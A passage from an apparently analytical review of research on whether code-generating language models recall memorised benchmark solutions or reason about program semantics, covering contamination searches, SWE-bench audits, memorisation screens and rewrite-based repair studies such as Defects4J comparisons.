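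These percentages apply to an unusual selection of code. The researchers used a small language model to select only functions whose logic an owner would want to keep confidential, and instructed it to reject textbook algorithms, contest solutions and tutorial code. Between 7% and 10% of functions passed. This filter excludes nearly everything in HumanEval or AlgoREval, as well as `sum_even`. The selection was sensible because the third condition rules out any logic that the unexposed model can write unaided. The study therefore shows that models can store logic apart from its wording, but it doesn't estimate how often they do so with benchmark exercises.

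The exposed models had also trained on much more than the functions under study, and some of that training may have made them better programmers. Meeus and colleagues accept that this could explain some cases. It is a possible explanation for a function with fairly predictable logic, but hardly for the commission rates.

Their data also suggests how a model can come to reproduce a function's logic without its wording. When the larger OLMo 3 model reproduced a Python function's behaviour in different text, the training data contained on average 83 other functions with similar meaning but different wording. For functions whose text and behaviour it failed to reproduce, the average was 14. This is a correlation, but it fits the sceptic's account well. If the training data contains dozens of versions of a procedure, a model has seen the kind of rewriting that researchers later use to test it.

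### Memory behind a reworded prompt

Every prompt in the functional memorisation study consisted of original training text, and only the output was new. A test of consistency under rewriting changes the prompt. A sceptic who explains a stable answer by memory therefore has to show that a model can also retrieve what it has stored when the prompt's wording was not in its training data.

*LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives four examples of memory that looks like generalisation, all based on the problem of finding the smallest rotation that brings a regular pentagon back to its original position. The model correctly answers 72 degrees. The paper describes the second prompt as a rephrasing, but the printed prompt is about a hexagon, and the model correctly answers 60 degrees. The third prompt contains only the keywords "minimum rotation degrees, regular pentagon, symmetry", and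 the model again answers 72. The fourth is about a polygon with 4.5 sides, and the model answers 80.

He and colleagues think the keyword answer is unlikely to come from real reasoning, but the keywords contain everything needed to divide 360 by 5. The hexagon answer is evidence against simple recall, since a model that had only stored the answer to the pentagon problem would have said 72. All four answers follow from dividing 360 by the number of sides, a rule the model applied even where no such polygon exists in ordinary geometry. The examples, which are about mathematics rather than code, are compatible with the model having stored that rule, but also with it having understood the rule.

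The same paper describes a detector trained on how a model's preference for an answer develops from layer to layer. This preference tended to settle earlier on problems whose text the model could complete from memory. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the detector flagged 95.6% of these problems in their original wording and 63.1% after rephrasing, compared with 2.2% of rephrased problems published after the model's release. Some trace of familiarity therefore seems to survive rewording. However, the familiar and new problems came from different collections, and the detector may partly have learned to tell the collections apart. That difference cannot explain the result for Llama-3.1-8B, where training the model on a set of problems raised the share that the detector flagged from 2.2% to as much as 45.1%.

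For code, a training experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues tests this more directly, and its results are a problem for the sceptic. They split MBPP into halves, trained a small OLMo 3 model on one half and tested it on both in the original wording. Training on exact copies of the tasks raised the score by 17 points on the trained half and by 9 points on the other. The extra 8 points look like memory of particular tasks. Training on reworded versions instead raised the score by only 2 points on the trained half and by 7 points on the other, so having seen a particular task no longer gave an advantage. The remaining gain came from a broader familiarity with the kind of task found in MBPP, and it mostly didn't carry over to related benchmarks.

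Some larger and newer models can evidently reproduce stored code, in something close to its original wording, from a prompt that is new to them. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 recent models to build 186 whole software projects. Each task came from a real project on GitHub, but the model saw only a newly written specification of how the software should behave. It had no internet access and started from an empty folder. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote code that overlapped with the original project by more than 50% on between 24 and 30 tasks, counted in sequences of twelve tokens. Eight of the other models never passed that mark. The specifications deliberately left the internal design open, and all models worked from the same ones, so the specifications can hardly account for the overlap. Each of the three models stayed below the mark on at least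 156 tasks, and we cannot tell from the overlap whether they could have solved the other tasks without stored code.

One likely way for a model to get from a new description to stored code is to name the algorithm first. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, gave four reasoning models of 4 to 31 billion parameters tasks that described a problem, such as finding the shortest paths through a network, without naming the algorithm that solves it. When the researchers stopped the models from writing the algorithm's name as they worked, success rates dropped by 23.2 points on average. Apparently the models often turned the description into a name and then used the name to recall the procedure. A model that works this way will give a stable answer under any rewording that still lets it identify the problem.

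With the name blocked, the share of algorithms that a model solved at least once fell only from 98.8% to 92.5%, so the name was not essential. Blocking a word may also hinder a model that reasons in words, regardless of what it remembers.

Zhao and colleagues also trained three small models to stop revealing what they knew about an algorithm, a procedure called unlearning, and then gave them a task that required it. For 9 of the 20 algorithms, no model ever succeeded without hints. Step-by-step hints led to at least some successes on all nine, so the models could still write the code but lacked the idea. These models therefore probably depended on recall for the harder algorithms. They recovered the other eleven without hints, and Gemma-4-12B found Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm again in 88.3% of its attempts. It may have derived the algorithm, or the unlearning may have left traces of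 it. The researchers conclude that current models have limited ability to invent fundamental algorithms. That may be fair for models of this size, but it is no longer true of the best ones, as the new algorithm for minimum spanning trees shows.

### Whether stored logic is part of understanding

A supporter of the semantic view could accept most of this evidence and object only to the conclusion. Programmers who need a binary search remember how it goes and fit it to the names and data at hand, rather than deriving it from first principles, and nobody takes this as a sign that they don't understand it. If a model has stored a procedure in a form it can use under any wording and in any programming language, it has stored what the program does, and that is at least part of what people mean by understanding a program.

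Maveli and colleagues' definitions show how hard it is to separate remembering from understanding. They define recitation in contrast to understanding what a program computes, which suggests that a model could retrieve a solution and also understand it. Later in the paper, they contrast retrieval itself with understanding, by which they now mean deriving a solution through reasoning.

The commission example also gives some support to the view that models understand the tasks. To replace a loop over thresholds with a chain of `if` statements that still returns the right rates, a model has to preserve the code's behaviour while changing its form. That is a semantic skill, even when the content comes from memory. The sceptic can answer that the training data held many similar functions in other forms, so the model might have taken the form from one and the numbers from another.

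The objection changes what researchers should look for. A programmer who understands binary search can alter it, for example to find the first of several equal entries, while someone who has learned it by rote may produce the standard version even when that isn't what's needed. Whether stored logic counts as understanding depends partly on what the word means, but even if it does, researchers can still ask whether a model adapts that logic when the task requires something else.

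### Predictions of the three explanations

The disagreement is testable if each explanation has to predict results on more than one kind of task. If a model recalls surface text, its answers should depend on cues in that text. *When Names Disappear* (2025) found that accuracy on two benchmarks consistently fell when uninformative names replaced the meaningful ones in a program, and suggested that names may act as "access keys" to memorised material. If a model recalls stored logic, such changes should matter much less, and it may perform the same on meaning-preserving rewrites as a model that works out the semantics.

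Understanding and memory should lead to different answers when a task is rewritten so that the correct solution changes. A model that has recognised a familiar task may overlook the edit and give the familiar solution. *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (2025) proposes a Harmful Memorization Index for this kind of error. Held-out tasks can also distinguish understanding from memory if researchers know what the model has already seen and the tasks need more than a familiar procedure under a new description.

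| Explanation | Meaning-preserving rewrite | Meaning-changing edit | Held-out task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of surface text | Fails when the rewrite removes the cues that lead to the stored text | Usually gives the old answer, which is now wrong | Fails, unless the task closely resembles stored text |
| Recall of stored logic | Stays correct as long as the model recognises the task | Gives the old answer if the task still looks familiar; correct if the model has also stored the edited version | Correct if a familiar procedure solves it; fails if it needs a new one |
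| Working out the semantics | Stays correct, apart from slips on longer or harder code | Changes to the new correct answer | About as accurate as on familiar tasks of equal difficulty |

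## How much of the public benchmarks the models have already seen

A stable answer is better evidence of reasoning when the task is new to the model. Tasks from public benchmarks often aren't new, because their texts and solutions are on the open web, where developers collect training data. The developers of the leading models don't publish what they collected, so outsiders have to infer it, mostly from the models' output.

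### How benchmark tasks get into training data

The most direct way for a model to see a benchmark is through an exact copy in its training data. HumanEval has 164 tasks, each with a solution, and anyone can paste the whole set into a web page or a public repository.

With SWE-bench, a model can train on the solutions without training on the benchmark. Each task is a problem that a project's programmers have already fixed, so later versions of the project normally contain the fix. A developer could delete every copy of SWE-bench from the training data, keep the code of Django (a popular framework for building websites), and still train the model on the solutions to the Django tasks. The training data may also include a tutorial that restates a task, a Java translation of its solution, or release notes that describe what a fix changed.

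Some of MBPP's tasks may have been in training data before the benchmark existed. *MHPP* (2024) points out that the crowd workers who wrote the tasks could use the internet, and that nobody filtered out questions taken directly from websites.

A model that had memorised only one exact text of `sum_even` should do worse when the task is rewritten. But if the training data held many differently worded versions, contamination could itself make the model consistent across rewrites. The training data did hold many such versions of the functions whose logic OLMo 3 reproduced in Meeus and colleagues' study.

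Filtering may make contamination harder to detect. Filters that match text remove mainly exact copies, and the contamination they leave behind is the kind that rewritten tasks are least likely to expose.

A solution can also leak through the prompt, where the model can use it without having memorized it. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches generated by an older system based on GPT-4. For 32.67% of them, the problem report given to the model already contained the complete solution.

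### Searching the training data

When training data is public, researchers can search it for benchmark solutions. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two public collections, the Pile and the Stack, for solutions to HumanEval and MBPP. They compared each solution with every stretch of code of the same length and gave higher scores to pairs separated by fewer single-character edits. For the 500 closest stretches, they also compared syntax trees, which represent a program's structure and ignore its variable names. They used the higher of the two scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

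Comparing text and comparing syntax trees each catch copies that the other misses. One MBPP solution checks whether all the numbers in a list are different, and the Stack contained a function, `is_simple`, that does the same check on a graph. The two texts scored 79 for similarity and the syntax trees 93. Another solution appeared in the Stack with most of its lines commented out, which makes a computer ignore them, so its text scored 91 but its syntax tree scored 0.

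Riddell and colleagues found 12.2% of the HumanEval solutions in the Pile and 18.9% in the Stack, counting only scores of 100. For MBPP, the shares were 3.6% and 20.8%. The Stack's developers had already tried to remove both benchmarks from it by matching text.

StarCoderBase-15.5B, the largest model the researchers tested that had trained on the Stack, solved 72% of the tenth of MBPP tasks with the closest matches in that data and 22% of the tenth with the most distant matches. The StarCoderBase models also did better on tasks with solutions in the Stack than on the rest. This is unlikely to be because common tasks are easier, since models trained on the Pile, which contained far fewer of the MBPP solutions, generally did worse on those same tasks than on the rest.

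The search would still miss many reworded copies. A `while` version of `sum_even` has a different syntax tree from the `for` version, and if its names also differed, it might not have been among the 500 stretches that the researchers compared by structure. A perfect match, however, doesn't prove copying when a function is short and common. Estimates also depend heavily on the method. *MHPP* reports that a different detection tool flagged 65.4% of the MBPP test tasks. The models studied are small and date from 2023 or earlier, and no outsider can repeat the search on the data behind the leading models.

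### Measuring how surprising a solution is

Likelihood measures need the model's probabilities instead of its training data. The usual one is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a benchmark solution. For a text of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ,

NLL = −(1/*n*) · Σᵢ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. With natural logarithms, a model that gives every token a probability of 0.9 has an NLL of about 0.11, and one that gives every token 0.3 has an NLL of about 1.20. A low value suggests that the text is familiar.

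The text may just be predictable, though, as most of `sum_even` is. The measure can also miss a model that trained on a reworded solution, because the model may still give the original wording a low probability. Researchers also need to see the model's probabilities to compute the measure, and *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) notes that this rules out most models that developers offer only as an online service.

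### Asking for details that the prompt leaves out

A third approach, which works on any model that answers questions, is to withhold part of a task and check whether the model can supply it anyway. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models from 2024 and 2025 the name of a project and a problem report, but none of the project's code. The models had to name a file that the programmers had changed to fix the problem. OpenAI's o3 did best on SWE-bench Verified, naming a correct file for 76% of the problems.

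The researchers repeated the test on three other sets of tasks: 200 tasks from the rest of SWE-bench, 217 newer problems from the same twelve projects, and 245 problems from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and PyTorch. In their chart, the ten models average 67% on SWE-bench Verified, about 64% on the rest of SWE-bench, and 50% on each of the other two sets. The paper's summary gives 53% as the highest score on the seven outside projects, but the chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude 4 Opus.

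Some problem reports mention a file path. When the researchers excluded reports with paths or import statements, the average gap between SWE-bench Verified and the newer problems grew from 17 points to 19.5, so the models weren't just copying paths from the prompt.

A right answer on one task is weak evidence that a model remembers it, since a programmer who knows scikit-learn, a machine learning library, could guess which file defines `RidgeClassifierCV`. Comparing sets of tasks is more informative. Liang and colleagues suggest that the models remember particular tasks and are also biased towards the twelve projects in the benchmark. Their results fit the first explanation better. If general familiarity with the twelve projects had helped much, the models should have done better on newer problems from those projects than on problems from other projects, but the averages were about the same.

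The set of newer problems is a rough version of another common method, which compares tasks from before and after a model's training cutoff. Most of these problems were newer than SWE-bench, but not necessarily newer than the models' training data. Even with the right dates, such comparisons can mislead because newer tasks may be harder, or a project may have moved its files since the training data was collected. A new task can also be a near copy of an old one, in which case its date is weak evidence of what the model has seen.

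Two further tests asked the models for code. In one, the researchers deleted the functions that the programmers had changed and had eight models write them again from the problem report and the rest of the file. For Claude 4 Opus, 34.9% of the five-token sequences in its code also occurred in the real fix on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18.2% on the newer problems and 13.9% on the outside projects. In the other test, the models saw only the code before a changed passage. The share of tasks in which a model reproduced at least one passage of the fix exactly ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. This test had no comparison with newer tasks, and a changed passage can be a single line that a good programmer would guess.

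### OpenAI's decision to stop reporting the score

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, contamination and flawed tests.

To look for contamination, the company had GPT-5 prompt three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview). GPT-5 had the full text of each task and its solution, and 15 turns per task to elicit details from the other model. For the strongest cases, a judge model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) later used a more gradual test, which reveals a problem report to the model piece by piece.

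Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem report and the fix, including the line numbers of the change. GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It wrote the exact condition from the fix, which also covers a missing password, though the hint didn't mention passwords.

The published example for Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker. The model quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word, but the fix deleted those lines. They were in the old version of the project, which a model normally receives along with the task. The quotation therefore proves that Claude had seen the project's code, but not that it had seen the solution.

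All three models could recall at least some of the 500 tasks, but OpenAI did not publish how many. Its method was also designed to extract as much memorized material as possible. A model that can reproduce a fix when another model prompts it for 15 turns may not use that memory when simply asked to solve the problem.

The figure that people most often quote from this audit, 59.4%, comes from a review of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve reliably in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests required a particular function name or checked for features that the description never mentioned. Such tests lower scores by rejecting correct programs, whereas contamination raises scores, so the 59.4% figure does not measure contamination.

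Memorization is especially useful on tasks with faulty tests. The tests for one Django task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning on this task mentioned that Django had introduced the parameter around version 4.1. A model without that information could have solved the problem as described and still failed. A high score may therefore partly reflect memorized requirements that the model couldn't have worked out from the description.

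OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its probes found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. It later withdrew the recommendation because of flawed tasks. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reviewers estimate that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

### Screening the models' answers

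Anthropic continued to report SWE-bench scores for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, but screened the answers for signs of memorisation. According to the system card, a report that the company publishes with a new model, a Claude model compared every patch with the project's own fix and estimated the probability that the patch came from memory. It looked for signs such as distinctive comments, and Anthropic instructed it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer's solution would need to have. A simpler check searched for long overlaps between comments. If any attempt by any of the models looked suspicious, Anthropic removed that task for all of them.

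Setting the threshold at a probability of 0.7 removed 8–15% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual. Mythos Preview had scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 13.1 points more than Claude Opus 4.6. Removing the tasks reduced its lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points across the three benchmarks, and Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at every other threshold. Anthropic concluded that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement, and it observed similar gains on private benchmarks that were not in any training data.

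This is fairly good evidence about the difference between two models, but weaker evidence about how much either relies on memory, because the screen compares texts and could miss functional memorisation. Anthropic's curves suggest that Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder tasks, since its pass rate held steady as the company put suspicious tasks back, while the older models' rates fell.

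In one attempt, the model derived, built and tested a solution before it seemed to recall the project's fix. It then reproduced that fix's helper functions exactly, so its final patch would look like plain copying to anyone who hadn't seen the earlier work.

Contamination doesn't always raise a score. Anthropic found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, in its training data. It then edited 100 items so that the right answer changed but the difficulty stayed roughly the same. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the edited items than on the originals. If they had been recalling the old answers, they would have scored lower on the edited items. The result may not carry over to code, but it is a reason not to assume that a model answers a task from memory whenever the task was in its training data.

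Song tested for memorisation by checking how much a model's answers vary. Song assumes that a model that recalls a patch will write the same one each time, while a model that reasons will arrive at somewhat different programs, even at settings meant to minimise randomness. Claude Opus 4.6 solved nine tasks from SWE-bench Verified five times each, in separate sessions. On two tasks, it wrote the same patch every time, very close to the project's fix and without any visible reasoning. On a third, its patches were nearly identical to one another but unlike the project's fix. Its patches varied on the other six, including the task for which Opus 4.5 had quoted the deleted lines. Song counts that task's contamination label as a false alarm.

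In Song's test, consistency counts against a model because it suggests memory. That doesn't contradict the semantic view, because Song measured whether the text stayed the same when the task was unchanged, while consistency under rewriting concerns what the programs do. But identical text is weak evidence of memory when a fix is short. One of the two tasks with identical patches needed only a small change to a pattern for valid usernames, and the problem report appears to spell out the corrected pattern, so Claude could have copied it from the prompt. Nine tasks and one model are also too few to support Song's suggestion that a model either recalls a solution completely or reasons it out.

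### Overlap in larger and newer tasks

For the newest models, the clearest evidence of stored code comes from E2E-SWE, in which models build whole projects from a specification. Ding and colleagues measured overlap as follows. Let *G*₁₂ be all the sequences of twelve consecutive tokens in the model's code, and *R*₁₂ those in the original project, with repetitions counted. Then

containment = |*G*₁₂ ∩ *R*₁₂| / |*G*₁₂|.

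Containment is the share of the model's twelve-token sequences that also occur in the original. Twelve tokens is long enough to exclude most chance matches, but it also means that small changes can hide a copy. The renamed version of `sum_even` has zero containment in the original because every twelve-token sequence includes at least one changed name.

The three Claude models that exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks also exceeded 75% on some of them: Fable 5 on 13, Opus 5 on 10 and Opus 4.8 on 8. Opus 4.8 reached 98.49% on one task.

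But the overlap did not guarantee success. On tasks with more than 50% overlap, Fable 5's success rate was 0.6 points lower than on the remaining tasks, while Opus 5's was 9.6 points higher and Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher. Opus 5 had 25 such tasks, so its difference amounts to two or three tasks and could easily be chance. Even if memory caused the whole difference, it would account for only about 1.3 points of the model's overall score of 67.7%. A likely reason for the small effect is that a project must pass every test, so one wrong or missing part fails it. The overlap measure also covers only the code that the model wrote, so it can be high even when the model left out much of the original.

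The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence that models can do these tasks without reciting the original code. The model completed 61.2% of them, and its containment did not exceed 14.35% on any task. It may have remembered designs or algorithms, which containment cannot detect, but it did not write out long stretches of the original projects.

Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, found no clear sign of copying in a set of tasks with newly written descriptions. In its refactoring tasks, a model must restructure code without changing its behaviour, and the reference solution is a change that programmers made to a public project. The researchers measured the overlap between each passing patch and the reference by dividing the number of added lines they shared by the number of different added lines in the two together. The average overlap was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and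 0.35 for GPT-5.4. In test-writing tasks, it was 0.08–0.11.

The paper understates the similarity in the refactoring results when it describes them as a third to a half of the lines in common. If two patches have ten added lines each and share five, the measure is five shared lines out of 15 distinct ones, or 0.33. For patches of equal length, averages of 0.35 and 0.51 therefore correspond to roughly half and two thirds of the lines. This similarity need not come from memory, because refactoring often moves code that the model can already see, and 64% of the tasks prescribe the interface of the result. However, Raghavendra and colleagues say their comparison cannot rule out contamination.

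The results from SWE Atlas and E2E-SWE are compatible, although they seem to conflict. Both tested Claude Opus 4.6, whose containment on E2E-SWE never exceeded 33.34%. The three models with heavy overlap were all newer, and SWE Atlas did not test them.

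## Whether scores fall after a rewrite because the task is less familiar or because it is harder

If a model has probably seen a task before and does worse on a rewritten version, the lower score alone doesn't show why. The rewrite may have removed something the model remembered, or it may have made the task harder. For example, a program full of names like `TYesQRBm` would slow down any programmer, including one who had never seen the original.

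Researchers can separate the two causes by applying the same rewrites to tasks the model has probably seen and to held-out tasks. If rewriting only makes tasks harder, both scores should fall. If it only removes familiar cues, the score on held-out tasks should stay where it was. When both happen at once, the fall on held-out tasks measures the added difficulty, and the rest of the fall on familiar tasks is the effect of familiarity:

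effect of familiarity = fall on familiar tasks − fall on held-out tasks

Whether familiarity seems to affect the fall in scores can depend on how the fall is measured. Suppose a rewrite lowers a model's score from 80% to 70% on familiar tasks and from 40% to 35% on held-out ones. The fall is five percentage points larger on the familiar tasks, but both scores fell by an eighth, so familiarity seems to have no effect when the falls are measured as proportions. A rewrite can only cause failures on tasks the model would otherwise have solved, so the proportional measure is fairer when the starting scores are far apart.

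The comparison also needs familiar tasks on which a model has room to do worse. The leading systems now solve almost every task in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired edition of SWE-bench Pro. The fixes are older than the models, so a model may have learned them in training, even though the test conditions stop it from looking them up. A model this strong might keep its score after a rewrite even if it had solved the original tasks from memory.

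Held-out tasks are still partly familiar. A bug reported in Django last month is new, but most of the code around it, including the names, is old. Renaming removes this familiarity too, so scores on held-out tasks can fall for the same reason as scores on familiar ones. Subtracting the drop on held-out tasks from the drop on familiar tasks would then understate the effect of familiarity.

### Contest problems from two periods

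Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind in *Beyond Retrieval* while building a benchmark for code search. They took two batches of programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, 167 from September 2024 to January 2025 and 175 from January to April 2025. A language model changed the names, story and examples in each problem, and people checked that the underlying task was still the same.

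After the tasks were rewritten, Claude Sonnet 4.5's Pass@1 fell on the older batch but changed little on the newer one. Gemini 3 Flash's Pass@1 fell on both batches and in all five programming languages tested.

We would expect Claude's result if it remembered some of the older problems and the rewrites added little difficulty. Gemini's result is harder to interpret, because it may have seen both batches in training or may handle the rewritten wording less well. Xue and colleagues attribute the falls in Gemini's score to recognition of the original problems, but without a batch on which its score held steady, they can't rule out the wording as the cause.

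### Rewritten bugs from Java projects

*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* is the most detailed study of bug repair. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to fix bugs in Java functions. They took the bugs from Defects4J, a widely used collection of 854 bugs from mature projects, and from GitBug-Java, whose 199 bugs date from January to October 2023, and kept only those that a programmer had fixed within a single function.

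The researchers rewrote the code in nine ways. They replaced the names of functions, parameters and variables with synonyms, turned `for` loops into `while` loops, and made small structural changes such as writing `b == a` for `a == b`. Each model received a function, its documentation, a failing test and the resulting error messages. It made ten separate attempts at the original version and ten at the rewritten one. Its success rate was the share of attempts that produced at least one patch passing all the tests. The commercial models could submit up to five patches per attempt, and the open models could submit one.

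The averages below cover only the bugs that a model fixed at least once in their original form.

| Benchmark | Model | Bugs counted | Original | Rewritten | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.31% | 72.42% | −4.89 |
| Defects4J | GPT-4o | 349 | 65.93% | 61.92% | −4.01 |
| Defects4J | GPT-4o-mini | 279 | 57.17% | 51.36% | −5.81 |
| Defects4J | Gemma 2 27B | 201 | 44.38% | 36.07% | −8.31 |
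| Defects4J | Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.08% | 19.11% | −15.98 |
| Defects4J | Mistral 7B | 110 | 25.64% | 18.73% | −6.91 |
| Defects4J | StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 13.89% | 6.11% | −7.78 |
| GitBug-Java | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 68.11% | 68.38% | +0.27 |
| GitBug-Java | GPT-4o | 17 | 50.59% | 52.35% | +1.76 |
| GitBug-Java | GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 55.33% | 46.67% | −8.67 |

All seven falls on Defects4J are statistically significant, but none of the changes on GitBug-Java are. In one extreme case, Claude 3.7 fixed a Defects4J bug in all ten attempts before the rewrite and in none afterwards. These results are close to what we would expect if the models had memorised Defects4J, the older benchmark, but not GitBug-Java.

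However, some of the fall on Defects4J comes from the choice of bugs. Suppose a model has a chance *p* of fixing a bug in any one attempt and the rewrite makes no difference. It fixes the bug at least once in ten attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Among bugs that get through this filter, the average original success rate is

*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰),

while the average rate on the rewritten versions is still *p*. If *p* is 10%, about 65% of such bugs get through. Their original success rate averages 15.4%, and their rewritten rate averages 10%. The score appears to fall by 5.4 points even though the rewrite had no effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean: the filter favours bugs on which the model was lucky the first time, and the luck doesn't carry over to the second set of attempts.

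This false fall approaches ten points for bugs that the model almost never fixes and is zero for bugs that it always fixes. For a given average, it is largest when the bugs are a mixture of these two kinds. With an original average of 77.31%, Claude 3.7 could almost never fix at most about a quarter of its bugs, so the filter should account for at most 2.5 points of its 4.89-point fall. For Llama 3.1, the limit is 7.2 of 15.98 points. For Mistral and StarCoder2, the filter could explain the whole fall. The effect of the rewrites on the stronger models is therefore probably real, but smaller than the falls in the table.

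Scores fell most on the bugs that De Koning and colleagues classed as easy, those with an original success rate of at least 70%. Regression to the mean would also contribute to this pattern, since a model that succeeds unusually often on a bug in its first ten attempts will tend to succeed less often in the next ten. The researchers could have avoided the problem by choosing bugs using one set of attempts and measuring the original success rate on another.

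GitBug-Java is also a poor held-out set. The paper's introduction describes GitBug-Java's bugs as newer than the models' training data, but the paper later dates the end of that data to October 2023 for the two GPT models and to about November 2023 for Claude 3.7. All the bugs date from January to October 2023, so they fall within the training periods. The comparison is therefore between an old, much-copied benchmark and a newer, less-copied one. It can still be informative, because repeated copies probably make a fix easier to remember, but a steady score on GitBug-Java doesn't show how the models handle code they have never seen.

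Its sample is also small. Most of the bugs were too hard for every model, which left between 15 and 37 per model. GPT-4o-mini's success rate on one of its 15 bugs dropped from 100% to 30%, which accounts for 4.7 points of the model's 8.67-point fall. With so few bugs, a fall of four or five points like those on Defects4J could easily have gone undetected.

They also checked whether scores fell more on code that was more familiar to the model, as measured by its negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the original file. Among the half of the bugs with the lowest NLL, scores fell more when the NLL was lower. The rank correlations were 0.303 for Gemma 2, 0.218 for Mistral and 0.165 for Llama 3.1. StarCoder2's was 0.401, but with so few bugs it was not significant.

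These correlations are modest, and they leave out the less familiar half of the bugs. For three of the four models, the falls grew again on the least familiar code. De Koning and colleagues suggest that the models are uncertain about such code and therefore easily thrown off. That is plausible, but it means that scores can fall sharply on both very familiar and very unfamiliar code. Models may also fix more of the bugs in predictable code, which tends to have a low NLL, so their scores on it have further to fall.

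The researchers ran the NLL analysis only on the four open models and the comparison with GitBug-Java only on the other three, so they did not have both kinds of evidence for any model.

The effects of particular rewrites don't point clearly to memory either. For Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, the rewrite most consistently linked to failure turns a chain of `else if` conditions into nested `if` statements. Deeper nesting makes code harder to follow, whether or not a model has seen the original. In the statistical results, renaming alone has no significant effect on Claude, and adding it to the nested conditions doesn't change the size of their effect. Yet the paper's conclusion singles out renaming as harmful to Claude 3.7, "likely because identifier names act as cues for memorized solutions".

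### The opposite verdict on Defects4J

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) also altered the code in Defects4J and concluded that models may have generalised from it. They tested eight open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters on 19 benchmarks, including three for program repair.

Their method assumes that a model that has memorised a text should fail abruptly after a small change to the input, while a model that has learned the underlying pattern should get worse gradually as changes add up. They call this the perturbation sensitivity hypothesis and illustrate it with GPT-4o, whose ability to complete a Shakespeare poem collapsed after slight changes to the text, while its completions of a recent BBC article got worse slowly.

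To measure this, they change each input in steps of increasing strength. Let *m*ₖ be the model's average score over several answers at step *k*. Then

sensitivity = maxₖ (*m*ₖ − *m*ₖ₊₁),

which is the largest drop between one step and the next. Suppose a model scores 0.90, 0.88, 0.40, 0.38 and 0.36 as the changes get stronger. Its sensitivity is 0.48, because of the drop from 0.88 to 0.40. Another model scores 0.90, 0.77, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.38. It loses almost as much in total, but its sensitivity is only 0.13. (The paper defines *m* as an average edit distance from a reference answer, for which higher would be worse. The subtraction measures a decline only if higher is better, as with the performance score in the paper's algorithm.)

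In program repair tasks, Djiré and colleagues gave random names to more and more variables. Sensitivity was 0.2–0.4 on Defects4J and 0.5–0.8 on the other two benchmarks, QuixBugs and ConDefects. They think the low values challenge the common worry that Defects4J has leaked into training data.

Both studies' measurements could be correct even though their results disagree, because they changed different things. Djiré and colleagues tried only one code change, replacing variable names with random ones. In the other study, renaming alone rarely lowered scores, except for Gemma 2, and structural rewrites had a larger effect. A model could be unaffected by new variable names but still rely on a familiar arrangement of conditions and loops.

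They also scored the answers differently. De Koning and colleagues ran each patch against the tests. A patch that writes `n % 2 == 1` instead of `n % 2 == 0` fails the tests but differs from the correct text by a single character. If a rewrite caused that mistake, the success rate would fall from 1 to 0, while a score based on edit distance would hardly change. A correct patch to renamed code passes the tests but differs from the reference wherever a new name appears, unless the researchers rename the reference as well. Those names make up more of the text in a short program, which may be one reason QuixBugs, a set of small exercises, had higher sensitivity.

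The two studies also tested different models and compared Defects4J with different benchmarks. De Koning and colleagues used a newer collection of real bugs, while Djiré and colleagues used QuixBugs and ConDefects. ConDefects had the highest sensitivity of the three benchmarks in the latter study, with a median of about 0.7. Its creators built it to address data leakage, so its sensitivity should have been low if sensitivity mainly measured memorisation. Djiré and colleagues offer an explanation based on difficulty, suggesting that its bugs require more context.

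They concede that high sensitivity may reflect a gap in a model's knowledge, and that low sensitivity may come from memory. If the training data contains many copies of a text, a model may learn to tolerate noise around that text without generalising any further, and they suggest that this may have happened with Defects4J. If so, their low sensitivity values are compatible with the leakage they set out to question. The measure can help locate tasks on which models are fragile, but without a held-out set it can't establish why they are fragile.

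### Disguising a whole project

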